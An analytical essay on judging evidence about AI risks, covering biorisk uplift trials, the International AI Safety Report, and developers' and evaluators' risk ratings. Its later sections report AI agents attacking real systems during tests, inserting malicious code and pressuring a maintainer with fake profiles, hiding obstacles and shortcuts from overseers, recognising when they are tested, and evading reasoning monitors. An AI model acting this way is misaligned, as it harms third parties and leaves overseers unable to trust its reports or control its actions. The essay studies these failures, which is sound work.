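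The critic answered that most of a tutor's help consists of ordinary laboratory questions, which closed models would answer too. Restricting open models would then do little unless developers also stopped closed models from teaching biology. This is a good objection to the policy, but it doesn't answer the experimenter's claim that models would make the work easier. Later uplift trials, which unlike the Llama experiment included people with only the internet, supported that claim for written tasks but not clearly for laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues, who ran one of those trials, cite the Llama experiment.

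### Where the post overstates its case

Several readers objected that the critic had blurred the difference between current and future models. Seger and colleagues wrote that existing models arguably fell short of the critical threshold for the most extreme risks, and added in a footnote that they did not claim existing models were already too risky to release. The critic accepted that this distinction deserved more attention, but maintained that the paper made its factual claims about an indefinite future and its policy recommendations about the present. This reply has some merit, since Seger and colleagues advised readers to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous enough to reach the threshold, and to implement measures immediately.

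The critic chose the paper as a fair sample of the evidence because many people in AI policy had praised it. One commenter pointed out that the people quoted praising it were its co-authors. The paper also argued against releasing weights because of cyberattacks, influence operations and the impossibility of recalling a model, but the critic did not check the citations for those arguments.

The sharpest accusation concerned Open Philanthropy, which had funded many of the organisations in the citation chain. The critic suggested that it might have overlooked the missing control groups, or might have received exactly the science it wanted. Commenters replied that Open Philanthropy had also paid for research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. An employee of another organisation it funded could recall only one project it had requested. Shared funding is a reason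 to check whether studies are independent, but it isn't evidence that anyone wanted a particular result.

A commenter who worked with the experimenters' organisation said that biosecurity researchers may hold convincing evidence that would be dangerous to publish. The critic thought that people who ask for laws on the basis of secret evidence should be especially careful with what they publish, because otherwise readers can't distinguish strong secret evidence from none.

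### A claim of safety with the same weakness

RAND (2024) found no significant difference in its trial of attack plans, but when it published the trial in January, it made the stronger claim that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) objected that this might overstate the results, because the trial tested only planning.

A few months later, *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the US technology think tank ITIF, used the result to argue against early regulation. It cited RAND's trial alongside OpenAI's, which had found "at most a mild uplift", and a white paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had set up. Only two of these three sources were trials. In the white paper, *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), the commission had written that "at this time" language models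 did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, but ITIF left out "at this time" when it quoted the sentence.

OpenAI's result also changed as others reported it. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, stayed close to the original. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, said in its subtitle that GPT-4 was "no more risky than online search", although its text called the model barely more helpful than the web. Another writer's forum post listed the same trial as evidence that AI does improve attempts to plan an attack. Because the gain was small and not significant, writers on both sides could cite it.

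Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made the most careful version of the reassuring claim in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from the end of 2024. They concluded that current language models did not pose an immediate risk, but warned against dismissing future risks. They also noted that the student experiment had no control group, and that the three studies with an internet comparison, by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, had all involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific.

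Peppin and colleagues' conclusion is still stronger than their table supports. The caption states that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table lists Anthropic's study as finding "minor uplift" of unclear significance. Peppin and colleagues then inferred from the non-significant results that the models did not meaningfully increase risk, which small trials can't establish. They also cited the commission's statement as echoing their conclusion, so a think tank's argument and an academic review both used the same sentence as support.

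None of these trials shows that models with published weights are safe. In the forum thread *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, Chris Leong pointed out that users of an open model could probably remove safeguards like those on the models RAND tested.

An institution's name is a poor guide to what the evidence shows. Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) argues that models could already guide motivated users towards such weapons. It dealt with newer models than RAND's earlier trial, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the trial. But citing "RAND" without a date could support either conclusion.

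### When language models choose the references

Language models now help write literature reviews, and they may choose references more uniformly than people do. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from three companies on 120 papers about one topic in machine learning. In each of 120 writing tasks, a model saw a random 30 of the papers and could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names, shuffled the dates, and hid the journals and citation counts.

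The twelve most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of a model's citations, depending on the model. Random choice would have given them 15.6%, which is more than a tenth because some papers are cited more often by chance. The most-cited papers were largely the same across models, even those from different companies, and the best mixture of models still left 55% of the concentration above the random level. Using several models would therefore do little to broaden a reading list.

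Eight human experts completed 53 of the same tasks. The twelve papers they chose most often received 18.9% of their citations, close to the 18.7% expected by chance for that number of tasks. On those tasks, the models' top twelve received between 24.5% and 31.9%. The models' choices were just as concentrated when they only had to list them, as the experts did. The human result is less certain because one person completed 41 of the 53 tasks. The test also covered one topic and only the choice among papers already shown. Still, if five people ask chatbots for the best papers on a risk and get the same ones, the lists are closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

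### Counting sources instead of citations

To count independent sources, a reader first has to write down the exact claim, including the models, the users and the comparison. For example, "Chatbots available in 2023 helped novices plan an attack better than the internet alone did" is specific enough to check, while "Language models increase biological risk" is too vague. The reader then follows each citation until it reaches data or an original argument. Citations that lead to the same data count once, and those that lead to a paper with nothing on the claim don't count.

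*Micropublications* proposes a format for scientific claims that would let software trace them to the underlying data and methods. Without such a format, tracing claims is slow, and authors can unintentionally hide that they relied on another source. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a paper from an intermediary but cite only the original. If the intermediary misread it, several writers may repeat the mistake while appearing to have read the original independently.

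The number of independent results matters because each one multiplies the odds that a claim is true. Suppose a result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent results like this would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, while ten citations to one such result would multiply them by only three. The student experiment multiplies the odds that chatbots help more than the internet does by about one, no matter how many people cite it, because its result was about equally likely whether or not that claim is true.

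Sources can also be partly independent, as when they share authors, methods or a contractor. If n studies are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as this number of independent studies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three studies and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5. Nobody knows the correlation for the trials that involved Gryphon Scientific. It might be small, but it is probably above zero, because a contractor's habits in designing tasks or grading answers could affect all three studies in the same direction. The student and Llama experiments also share two authors, Soice and the biologist Kevin Esvelt, and both lack the same control group.

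Shared authorship is common in research on AI risks. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They sorted authors by whether their papers used the vocabulary of AI safety, such as extreme risks and control, or of AI ethics, such as fairness and accountability. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. The figures for safety researchers and ethics researchers are lower, at 73.5% and 68.2%, probably because they include collaborations with people who work on both.

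Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship instead of citation, which they consider a noisier sign of contact between fields. Their study therefore doesn't show that the two groups ignore each other's work, but it gives a reason to check the author lists when several papers from one group agree.

By these rules, the policy paper's ten references contain one source that directly addresses whether models help more than the internet, and outsiders can't check it. ITIF's three references contain two trials that share a contractor. Following citations can't reveal studies that the writers left out, so neither count includes them. Greenberg found the six neglected papers by searching the whole database for the claim, and readers who want to know what is missing have to do the same.

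## The International AI Safety Report: a review by an expert panel

Few policymakers have time to trace citations, so they rely on experts to read and summarise the studies. The best-known summary of AI risks is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments asked for at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026 and cites more than 1,200 works. It covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks.

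### Who writes it and who decides

The UK government commissions the report and chose its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute provide administrative support, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to continue this support until the report has a long-term international home.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for producing the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers, and decides the report's scope and final wording. Governments choose the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts. For the 2026 edition, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members.

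The rules call for "only high-quality sources" but don't define quality. Because the field moves quickly, they allow work that has not been peer-reviewed. They don't require a search protocol, and Bengio and colleagues don't mention one when describing their process, so the report is a narrative review. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025.

Outside specialists review early drafts of each part. The panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society then review a combined draft. Bengio and colleagues thank 18 companies for this, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose tests and safeguards the report discusses. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate".

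When panel members disagree, Bengio and the support staff try to reach a consensus. If they fail, Bengio decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

These organisational rules formally applied only to the first report, and the UK government said it would review them before later ones. Its notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still refers readers to them, so they probably applied to the second edition too.

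Descriptions of the report tend to overstate how many people wrote or endorse it. The press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), calls it "authored by" more than 100 independent experts, but Bengio and colleagues give the writing team as a little over 30 people. Most of the others advised or reviewed, and the panel "provided technical feedback only". A disclaimer adds that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including Bengio, or of any government. The report therefore doesn't claim that 100 experts agree with any particular sentence.

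### Nine references for one finding

One of the report's main findings, stated in its executive summary, is that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap.

The chapter that supports the finding makes a narrower claim, that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. The summary's wording also covers other tests that developers use, including red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and uplift trials.

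The passage cites nine works. The first four support the general statement, the next three support a call to study AI systems in real use, and the last two are examples.

| Work cited | What it contributes | Links to companies or to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on building a science of evaluation (2025) | Argument | Marked as industry-affiliated; one author is on the writing team |
| Framework for evaluating AI in its social setting (2023) | Framework | Google DeepMind |
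| Guide to evaluating social impact (2023) | Framework | Marked as industry-affiliated; one author is on the writing team |
| Database of AI risks (2024) | Catalogue of risks | One author is on the writing team |
| Reporting card for human–AI systems (2025) | Template | – |
| Paper on testing how people and AI interact (2025) | Argument | One author was an informal reviewer |
| Review of problems with benchmarks (2025) | Literature review | – |
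| Experiment on models trained to sound warm (2025) | New data | – |
| Tests of a medical phone agent (2025) | New data | The company tested its own product |

The works are recent (six of the nine date from 2025), but none of the four cited for the general statement measures how well benchmark scores predict anything. They either argue that evaluators should look beyond benchmarks or list what an evaluation should cover. The arguments are reasonable, but a reader who sees four citations after a factual statement will probably expect four sets of results.

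Three of those four also have a co-author on the report's writing team. This is hard to avoid in a small field, and it doesn't show that the writers favoured their own work over better evidence. Bengio and colleagues usefully mark industry-affiliated references with an asterisk, but they have no equivalent mark for their own papers.

The two studies with new data don't quite support the report's inferences from them. In the first, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only once a model is in use. But the researchers found these errors in controlled tests of models they had trained for the experiment. Standard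 benchmarks missed the problem, but a developer could have found it before release with a better test.

The second study comes from Hippocratic AI, which sells AI agents that phone patients. Licensed clinicians assessed successive versions of its agent in more than 300,000 calls. Bengio and colleagues describe these as "real interactions" that revealed unsafe or ambiguous answers despite strong benchmark scores. The calls were part of safety testing, and the main result was that correct medical advice rose from about 80% in an early version to over 99% in the latest. This also supports the view that thorough testing finds what benchmarks miss. The reference has no asterisk, although the company was testing its own product.

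Both studies therefore support the chapter's narrower claim about benchmarks, but not the summary's claim about pre-deployment tests in general, because pre-deployment testing worked in both cases.

A nearby citation has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues cite the AILuminate paper for the statement that many benchmarks fail to measure what they claim to, but that paper mainly introduces one benchmark and explains its limits.

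### Evidence the passage leaves out

The report's reference list includes better evidence for the evaluation gap. In August 2025 the evaluator METR published a study of an AI agent on 18 real programming tasks. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough for the projects to accept without further work. The study compares a benchmark-style score with practical usefulness on the same tasks. It concerns usefulness and not safety, but the summary's claim covers both.

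The 2026 edition could not include the strongest evidence, a laboratory trial by Active Site, because the trial appeared in the same month as the report, after the December cut-off. In the trial, models that did well on written virology tests gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core tasks.

The passage also omits evidence that tests can be informative, such as OpenAI's finding that test results helped somewhat in ranking models by their behaviour in real use. A balanced account of the evaluation gap would need such studies, because they show the gap's size and direction. Without a search protocol, readers can't tell whether the writers found no such studies before the cut-off or didn't look for them.

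### How climate scientists state their confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a fixed vocabulary for stating how certain its findings are. Its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement separately as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a second scale on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

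Bengio and colleagues instead use ordinary phrases such as "early evidence" or "remains uncertain". This can work well. For example, they write that some experts consider it implausible that AI systems will escape human control while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, and they attribute the disagreement to different expectations about future systems. But they don't grade the evidence for the evaluation gap, so the sentence about it in the summary sounds as certain as one based on dozens of studies. IPCC authors would probably call the evidence limited and the agreement high, which would put their confidence in the middle of the scale.

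The IPCC uses "agreement" to mean that different lines of evidence support the same conclusion. Agreement among panel members is weaker evidence, especially when they reached it by editing a sentence. If a panel revises a statement until nobody objects, its members will end up agreeing whether the original statement was true or false, so their agreement is little evidence that it was true.

Editing for agreement also favours vague wording. Someone who thinks safety tests are nearly useless and someone who thinks they are good but imperfect can both accept that tests do "not reliably predict" risk. To see how far apart those two people can be, suppose that models' test scores and their real-world safety both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. The chance that the test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order is

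1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A test with a correlation of 0.3 gets the order right about 60% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss, while one with a correlation of 0.8 gets it right about 80% of the time. The same sentence describes both tests, though a regulator would use them very differently.

The IPCC has this problem too, and in one respect the problem is worse there, because governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. In the AI report, Bengio has the final say, so no government can veto a sentence. However, the IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so outsiders can see how the wording changed. The AI report's rules require only that panel members can have a remaining disagreement noted, so there is no record when a member accepts a vaguer sentence as a compromise.

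An anonymous poll of the panel before drafting would help. Members could estimate how well tests predict risk before seeing anyone else's answer, and the report could publish the range of answers. The 2026 edition takes a first step in another area by including forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute.

### GRADE's five questions

Medicine has a more detailed system, called GRADE, for rating confidence in a body of evidence. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence about a treatment's effects starts at high if it comes from randomised trials and at low if it comes from observational studies. Reviewers then ask five questions and lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem. They can also raise the rating, for example when an effect is very large.

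GRADE requires a precise question, and a suitable one for the evaluation gap is how well a model's test scores before release predict the harm it does afterwards. An ideal study would record many models' scores and then count harmful incidents in real use. The table applies the five questions to the two studies with data. It starts from a generous rating of high because one of them is a controlled experiment.

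| Question | The evidence cited | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias: could the methods have distorted the results? | The experiment compared models before and after training; Hippocratic AI assessed its own product | Down one level |
| Inconsistency: do the results conflict? | Both point the same way, but two studies are too few to judge | None |
| Indirectness: do the studies address a different question? | Neither compared scores before release with harm afterwards | Down two levels |
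| Imprecision: is the estimate too uncertain? | Neither estimates how well scores predict harm | Down one level |
| Publication bias: are results missing? | Developers have both test scores and usage data, and can choose what to publish | Suspected |

Indirectness and imprecision alone would be enough for the very low rating. Another reviewer might score a row differently, but the rating would be hard to change without a study that follows models from testing into use.

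A very low rating means that the studies provide little evidence about the size of the gap, not that tests predict harm well. There are other good reasons to expect a gap, including models' growing ability to recognise tests.

The rating also depends heavily on which claim is being rated. The warmth experiment directly tests whether a model can become less safe while its standard benchmark scores stay the same, and one clear example is enough to show that this can happen. That claim would deserve at least a moderate rating. The evidence is much weaker for the summary's general claim that pre-deployment tests don't reliably predict risk.

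### Why a panel might still be the right choice

A full systematic review often takes more than a year, and by then its evidence on AI would be badly out of date. The 2026 report is already dated. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November, METR had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve most of a set of month-long research tasks. The two measures differ, but the February figure is no longer a sound basis for judging current models.

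The studies also measure very different things, since the report covers topics such as fraud, biological weapons, jobs and companion chatbots. Even within one topic, a pooled estimate may mean little, as the uplift trials showed. Experts can explain why two trials disagree, which a formula can't do. GRADE would rate most evidence on AI risk as very low certainty, so its ratings would do little to help policymakers decide which risks to deal with first.

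Carnegie Endowment (2024) made a similar case before the first edition appeared, recommending an annual assessment of advanced AI led mainly by independent scientists and separate from a slower, broader United Nations process. It argued that the subject needs speed and technical depth, and that a purely scientific process under the UN might dilute the content on risk.

These are good reasons to have a panel write the review, but they don't justify every feature of the present procedure. The writers could publish their search terms and a list of the studies they considered for each main finding without pooling results. This would add much less work than a systematic review and would let outsiders check for selective citation.

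The panel also depends on developers for much of its evidence. One of the report's headline developments, that companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help with biological weapons, relies on the companies' own tests. Another, that attackers linked to states are using AI in cyber operations, relies on companies' own security analyses. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers keep much important information to themselves. Outsiders can't review data they don't have, whatever method they use, but a rating for each finding would at least show readers which findings this affects.

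### Criticism and replies

According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the report's writers wrote that one report a year can't keep up with a field that changes so quickly, so they began publishing shorter updates between editions. The first appeared in October 2025, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management the following month. The updates reduce the delay but not the other problems, since they follow a similar process with the same kind of advisory panel.

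Carnegie also wanted the annual assessment to include more of the world than the UK-led report did. Panel members now come from countries including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. But of the 33 people listed as lead writers, chapter leads, core writers or members of the writing group, only one has a listed affiliation outside Europe and North America, with Concordia AI in Beijing. The writers draft the text and the panel only comments on it, so the panel's wider membership has limited influence on which evidence the report includes.

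The 2026 edition also drops several subjects that the first one covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Bengio says the team consulted widely and decided to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is greatest, and to leave the rest to others such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. This division of labour is sensible, provided that readers don't take a subject's absence to mean it is unimportant.

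A criticism of the UN panel also applies to the *International AI Safety Report*. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* points out that other scientific bodies require members to declare their interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC collects them confidentially for a committee to check. The rules for the *International AI Safety Report* promise openness about contributors' interests, and the 2026 edition lists each contributor's employer, which is useful but doesn't show funding, shares or consulting work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed stricter membership criteria for the UN panel, recommending experts with no direct ties to industry or government.

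Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which released its preliminary report in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes one of the report's central points, that policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio and colleagues had made the same argument five months earlier, calling it the "evidence dilemma". The argument may well be right, and the UN panel's other members had to agree to adopt it. But a policymaker who finds it in both reports shouldn't count them as two independent assessments.

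## Overall risk judgements by developers and outside evaluators

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on AI in general, whereas developers and outside evaluators have to judge particular models. Their evidence is often private and includes test scores, monitoring logs, interviews with staff and reports of incidents. Because these have no common unit, developers and evaluators can't pool them the way statisticians pool trials. They have to weigh the evidence using their own judgement and choose a risk rating, such as "low".

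### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable "Model 2", which it uses only internally. One chapter deals with misalignment, which roughly means a model reasoning or acting in ways that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The danger is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

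Anthropic divides this risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations (pervasive), and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones (context-dependent). For each part,

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only to someone who can estimate its terms. Anthropic estimates them in words, through eight claims.

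| Claim | Main evidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't secretly get round oversight | Tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions | Strong abilities of this kind "unlikely" |
| Known misalignment does little harm | Misbehaviour seen so far | Expected harm low |
| No severe pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed | Earlier models, training experiments, alignment tests | Such misalignment very unlikely |
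| Unknown context-dependent misalignment does little harm | Mostly experience with earlier models | Expected harm low, but less sure |
| Safeguards limit harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring of internal use | Likely |
| Safeguards limit harm from pervasive misalignment | Partly the first claim | Somewhat likely |
| The eight routes to harm that Anthropic studied are enough | Staff analysis | Sufficient |
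| Nobody has planted misalignment on purpose | Difficulty of doing so unnoticed | Risk low |

The evidence is not weighted numerically, but the first claim matters most because several of the others treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as a sign that there is none. That inference works only if the models couldn't have hidden misbehaviour. Anthropic concedes that many of its claims would fail if the first one did.

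The third claim has a similar weakness. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence. It judges severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on two of them, only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, and "very unlikely" based on all four together. That is reasonable if the four are independent, but the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models both depend on misbehaviour being visible, so a model that could hide it would undermine both.

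The fifth claim rests partly on Anthropic's argument that a model would probably have to try many times to do serious harm, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If monitors had an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, they would catch at least one of ten about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. Its models had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet, and the company found out only by searching old transcripts. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that this search began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic has since found another from January.

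The monitors' mistakes may not be independent either. In a September assessment of these incidents, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing the model was doing was real. If the same reasoning works every time, a model that makes ten attempts is hardly more likely to be caught than one that makes a single attempt.

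Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a rating of "very low", its February rating, but it chose "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. Mowshowitz agreed with the change and noted that the last claim requires it anyway, because if the risk from planted misalignment alone is "low", the total risk can't be "very low".

The company also had to revise an older verdict on biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop a model helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The February verdict therefore relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off, and testing the filters would not have revealed that gap.

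### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR sorts its evidence into means (what the agents can do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would let them succeed).

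| | Anthropic, August 2026 | METR, February to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned models | Whether agents could start a rogue deployment and keep it running |
| Evidence | Alignment tests, training experiments, monitoring, incidents | METR's tests of internal and public models, unedited written reasoning, company information on AI use and monitoring, an exercise by testers working inside Anthropic, published research |
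| Weight | Greatest on models' inability to hide misbehaviour | None stated, but agents need means, motive and opportunity together |
| Verdict | Low | Small deployments plausible, highly robust ones beyond the agents' means |
| Stated confidence | Lowered because of recent incidents | "Plausibly" for small deployments, no hedge for highly robust ones |

The two verdicts are compatible. A small rogue deployment that staff soon shut down would not be a catastrophe, so agents could plausibly start one while the expected catastrophic harm stayed low. But "plausibly" and "low" are both imprecise. "Plausibly" could describe a chance of 5% or 60%, and a company deciding how much to spend on monitoring would want to know which.

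METR's reassuring conclusion also depends on only one of its three kinds of evidence, the agents' ability. METR concluded that the agents weren't yet able to make a deployment highly robust, not that they lacked a motive or that the companies' safeguards would have stopped them. Evidence about ability goes out of date quickly, and METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

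### Agreeing with a verdict but not with the argument

METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. That section concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

The evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the verdict. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

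METR's agreement with Anthropic's risk judgement is evidence about the risk, but not evidence that Anthropic's method of assessing it works. The company will need that method again for its next model.

In the autumn, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, but a summary that quoted only the first would leave out the warning.

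### A better average with a worse result inside it

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports mixed results. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

An average would show little change or a small improvement. But a model's failure to mention obstacles also affects other evidence, because users and reviewers often rely on the model's account of its work. If that account leaves out a missing file, the work looks better than it is, and anyone who judges the model by its reports will rate it too highly. A developer should therefore report this decline separately and check which other results relied on the model's own reports. OpenAI disclosed the decline and found that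 extra instructions in Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduced the omissions. Those instructions don't help people who use the models elsewhere.

The improvement in workplace tasks is also a little more doubtful than the decline, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better, but it is harder to see why it would hide more obstacles.

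### Google's two figures on shortcuts

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

How bad this is depends on what the percentages are shares of. Suppose they are shares of all the shortcuts taken. Out of every 100 shortcuts before the change, the model discussed 88.8 and kept quiet about 11.2. A fall of 61% leaves 34.6 discussed, and these are now 63.6% of the total, so the total is

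34.6 / 0.636 ≈ 54

The model would then take about 45% fewer shortcuts overall, but silent ones would rise from 11.2 to about 20. If the percentages are instead shares of all tasks, silent shortcuts more than tripled, and the total fell only if the model originally took open shortcuts in more than 41% of tasks.

Under either interpretation, someone who watched only the written reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement while the shortcuts that were hardest to detect became more common. The penalty applied to the same reasoning that was being measured, so the measurement no longer meant the same thing. When two indicators conflict and training has directly targeted one of them, the other deserves more weight. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

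### Severe misconduct that the system card did not predict

On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed an incident from its testing of Mythos 5. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

Anthropic's June system card gave readers little reason to expect this. In it, Anthropic wrote that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" and that the model generally responded to sensitive requests much as earlier models had. Both statements may be true, but they are about people misusing the model. The institute's test ran with those safeguards off, and the model did this while pursuing its assigned task.

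The card did contain milder warnings. Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, had found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. The institute had also found Mythos 5 much more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Two months earlier, in an update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had noted that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but judged that this didn't significantly raise the risk. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than" for previous models.

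So the developer had seen this kind of behaviour but underestimated how severe it could become. Anthropic's September assessment covers the four incidents in the company's own tests, not the institute's, but one of them also involved Mythos 5. The company concluded that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

A serious incident is proof that a model can behave this way but little evidence of how often it would, and the choice of denominator can make the behaviour look almost impossible or almost routine. The four incidents in Anthropic's tests involved seven runs:

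- Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, so the rate was about one in 69 million.
- Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts that it believed could have involved internet access. Six of the seven runs came from that search, a rate of about one in 23,500.
- In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

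The largest denominator is the least useful because in most of its transcripts the model had no opportunity or reason to attack anyone. The 80% rate applies only to a situation built to provoke the behaviour. A risk estimate needs both the rate in such situations and how often they come up, and nobody has published an estimate of the latter.

Newer models did better in the simulation. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about inferring how they would behave in the real world.

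### Why twenty passed tests may count as one

Evaluation awareness can affect every behaviour test at once. If a model passes a deception test because it recognises the test, it may well recognise the sabotage and manipulation tests too, and adding more tests would then repeat the same error.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes every test, and an unsafe model that doesn't recognise tests passes each one half the time. Now add a chance a that an unsafe model recognises all the tests and behaves well throughout. The chance that an unsafe model passes n tests is

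q = a + (1 − a) × 0.5ⁿ

and the chance that a model which has passed them all is unsafe is

0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8)

| Tests passed | No evaluation awareness (a = 0) | 30% chance of recognising every test (a = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 7.0% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 7.0% |

Without evaluation awareness, ten tests are nearly enough to settle whether the model is safe. With a 30% chance of it, the estimated probability that the model is unsafe stops falling at 7%, and the last ninety tests add nothing. The inputs are invented, and real cases are less tidy because a model may recognise only some tests, but the estimate has a floor whenever one cause can make an unsafe model pass every test.

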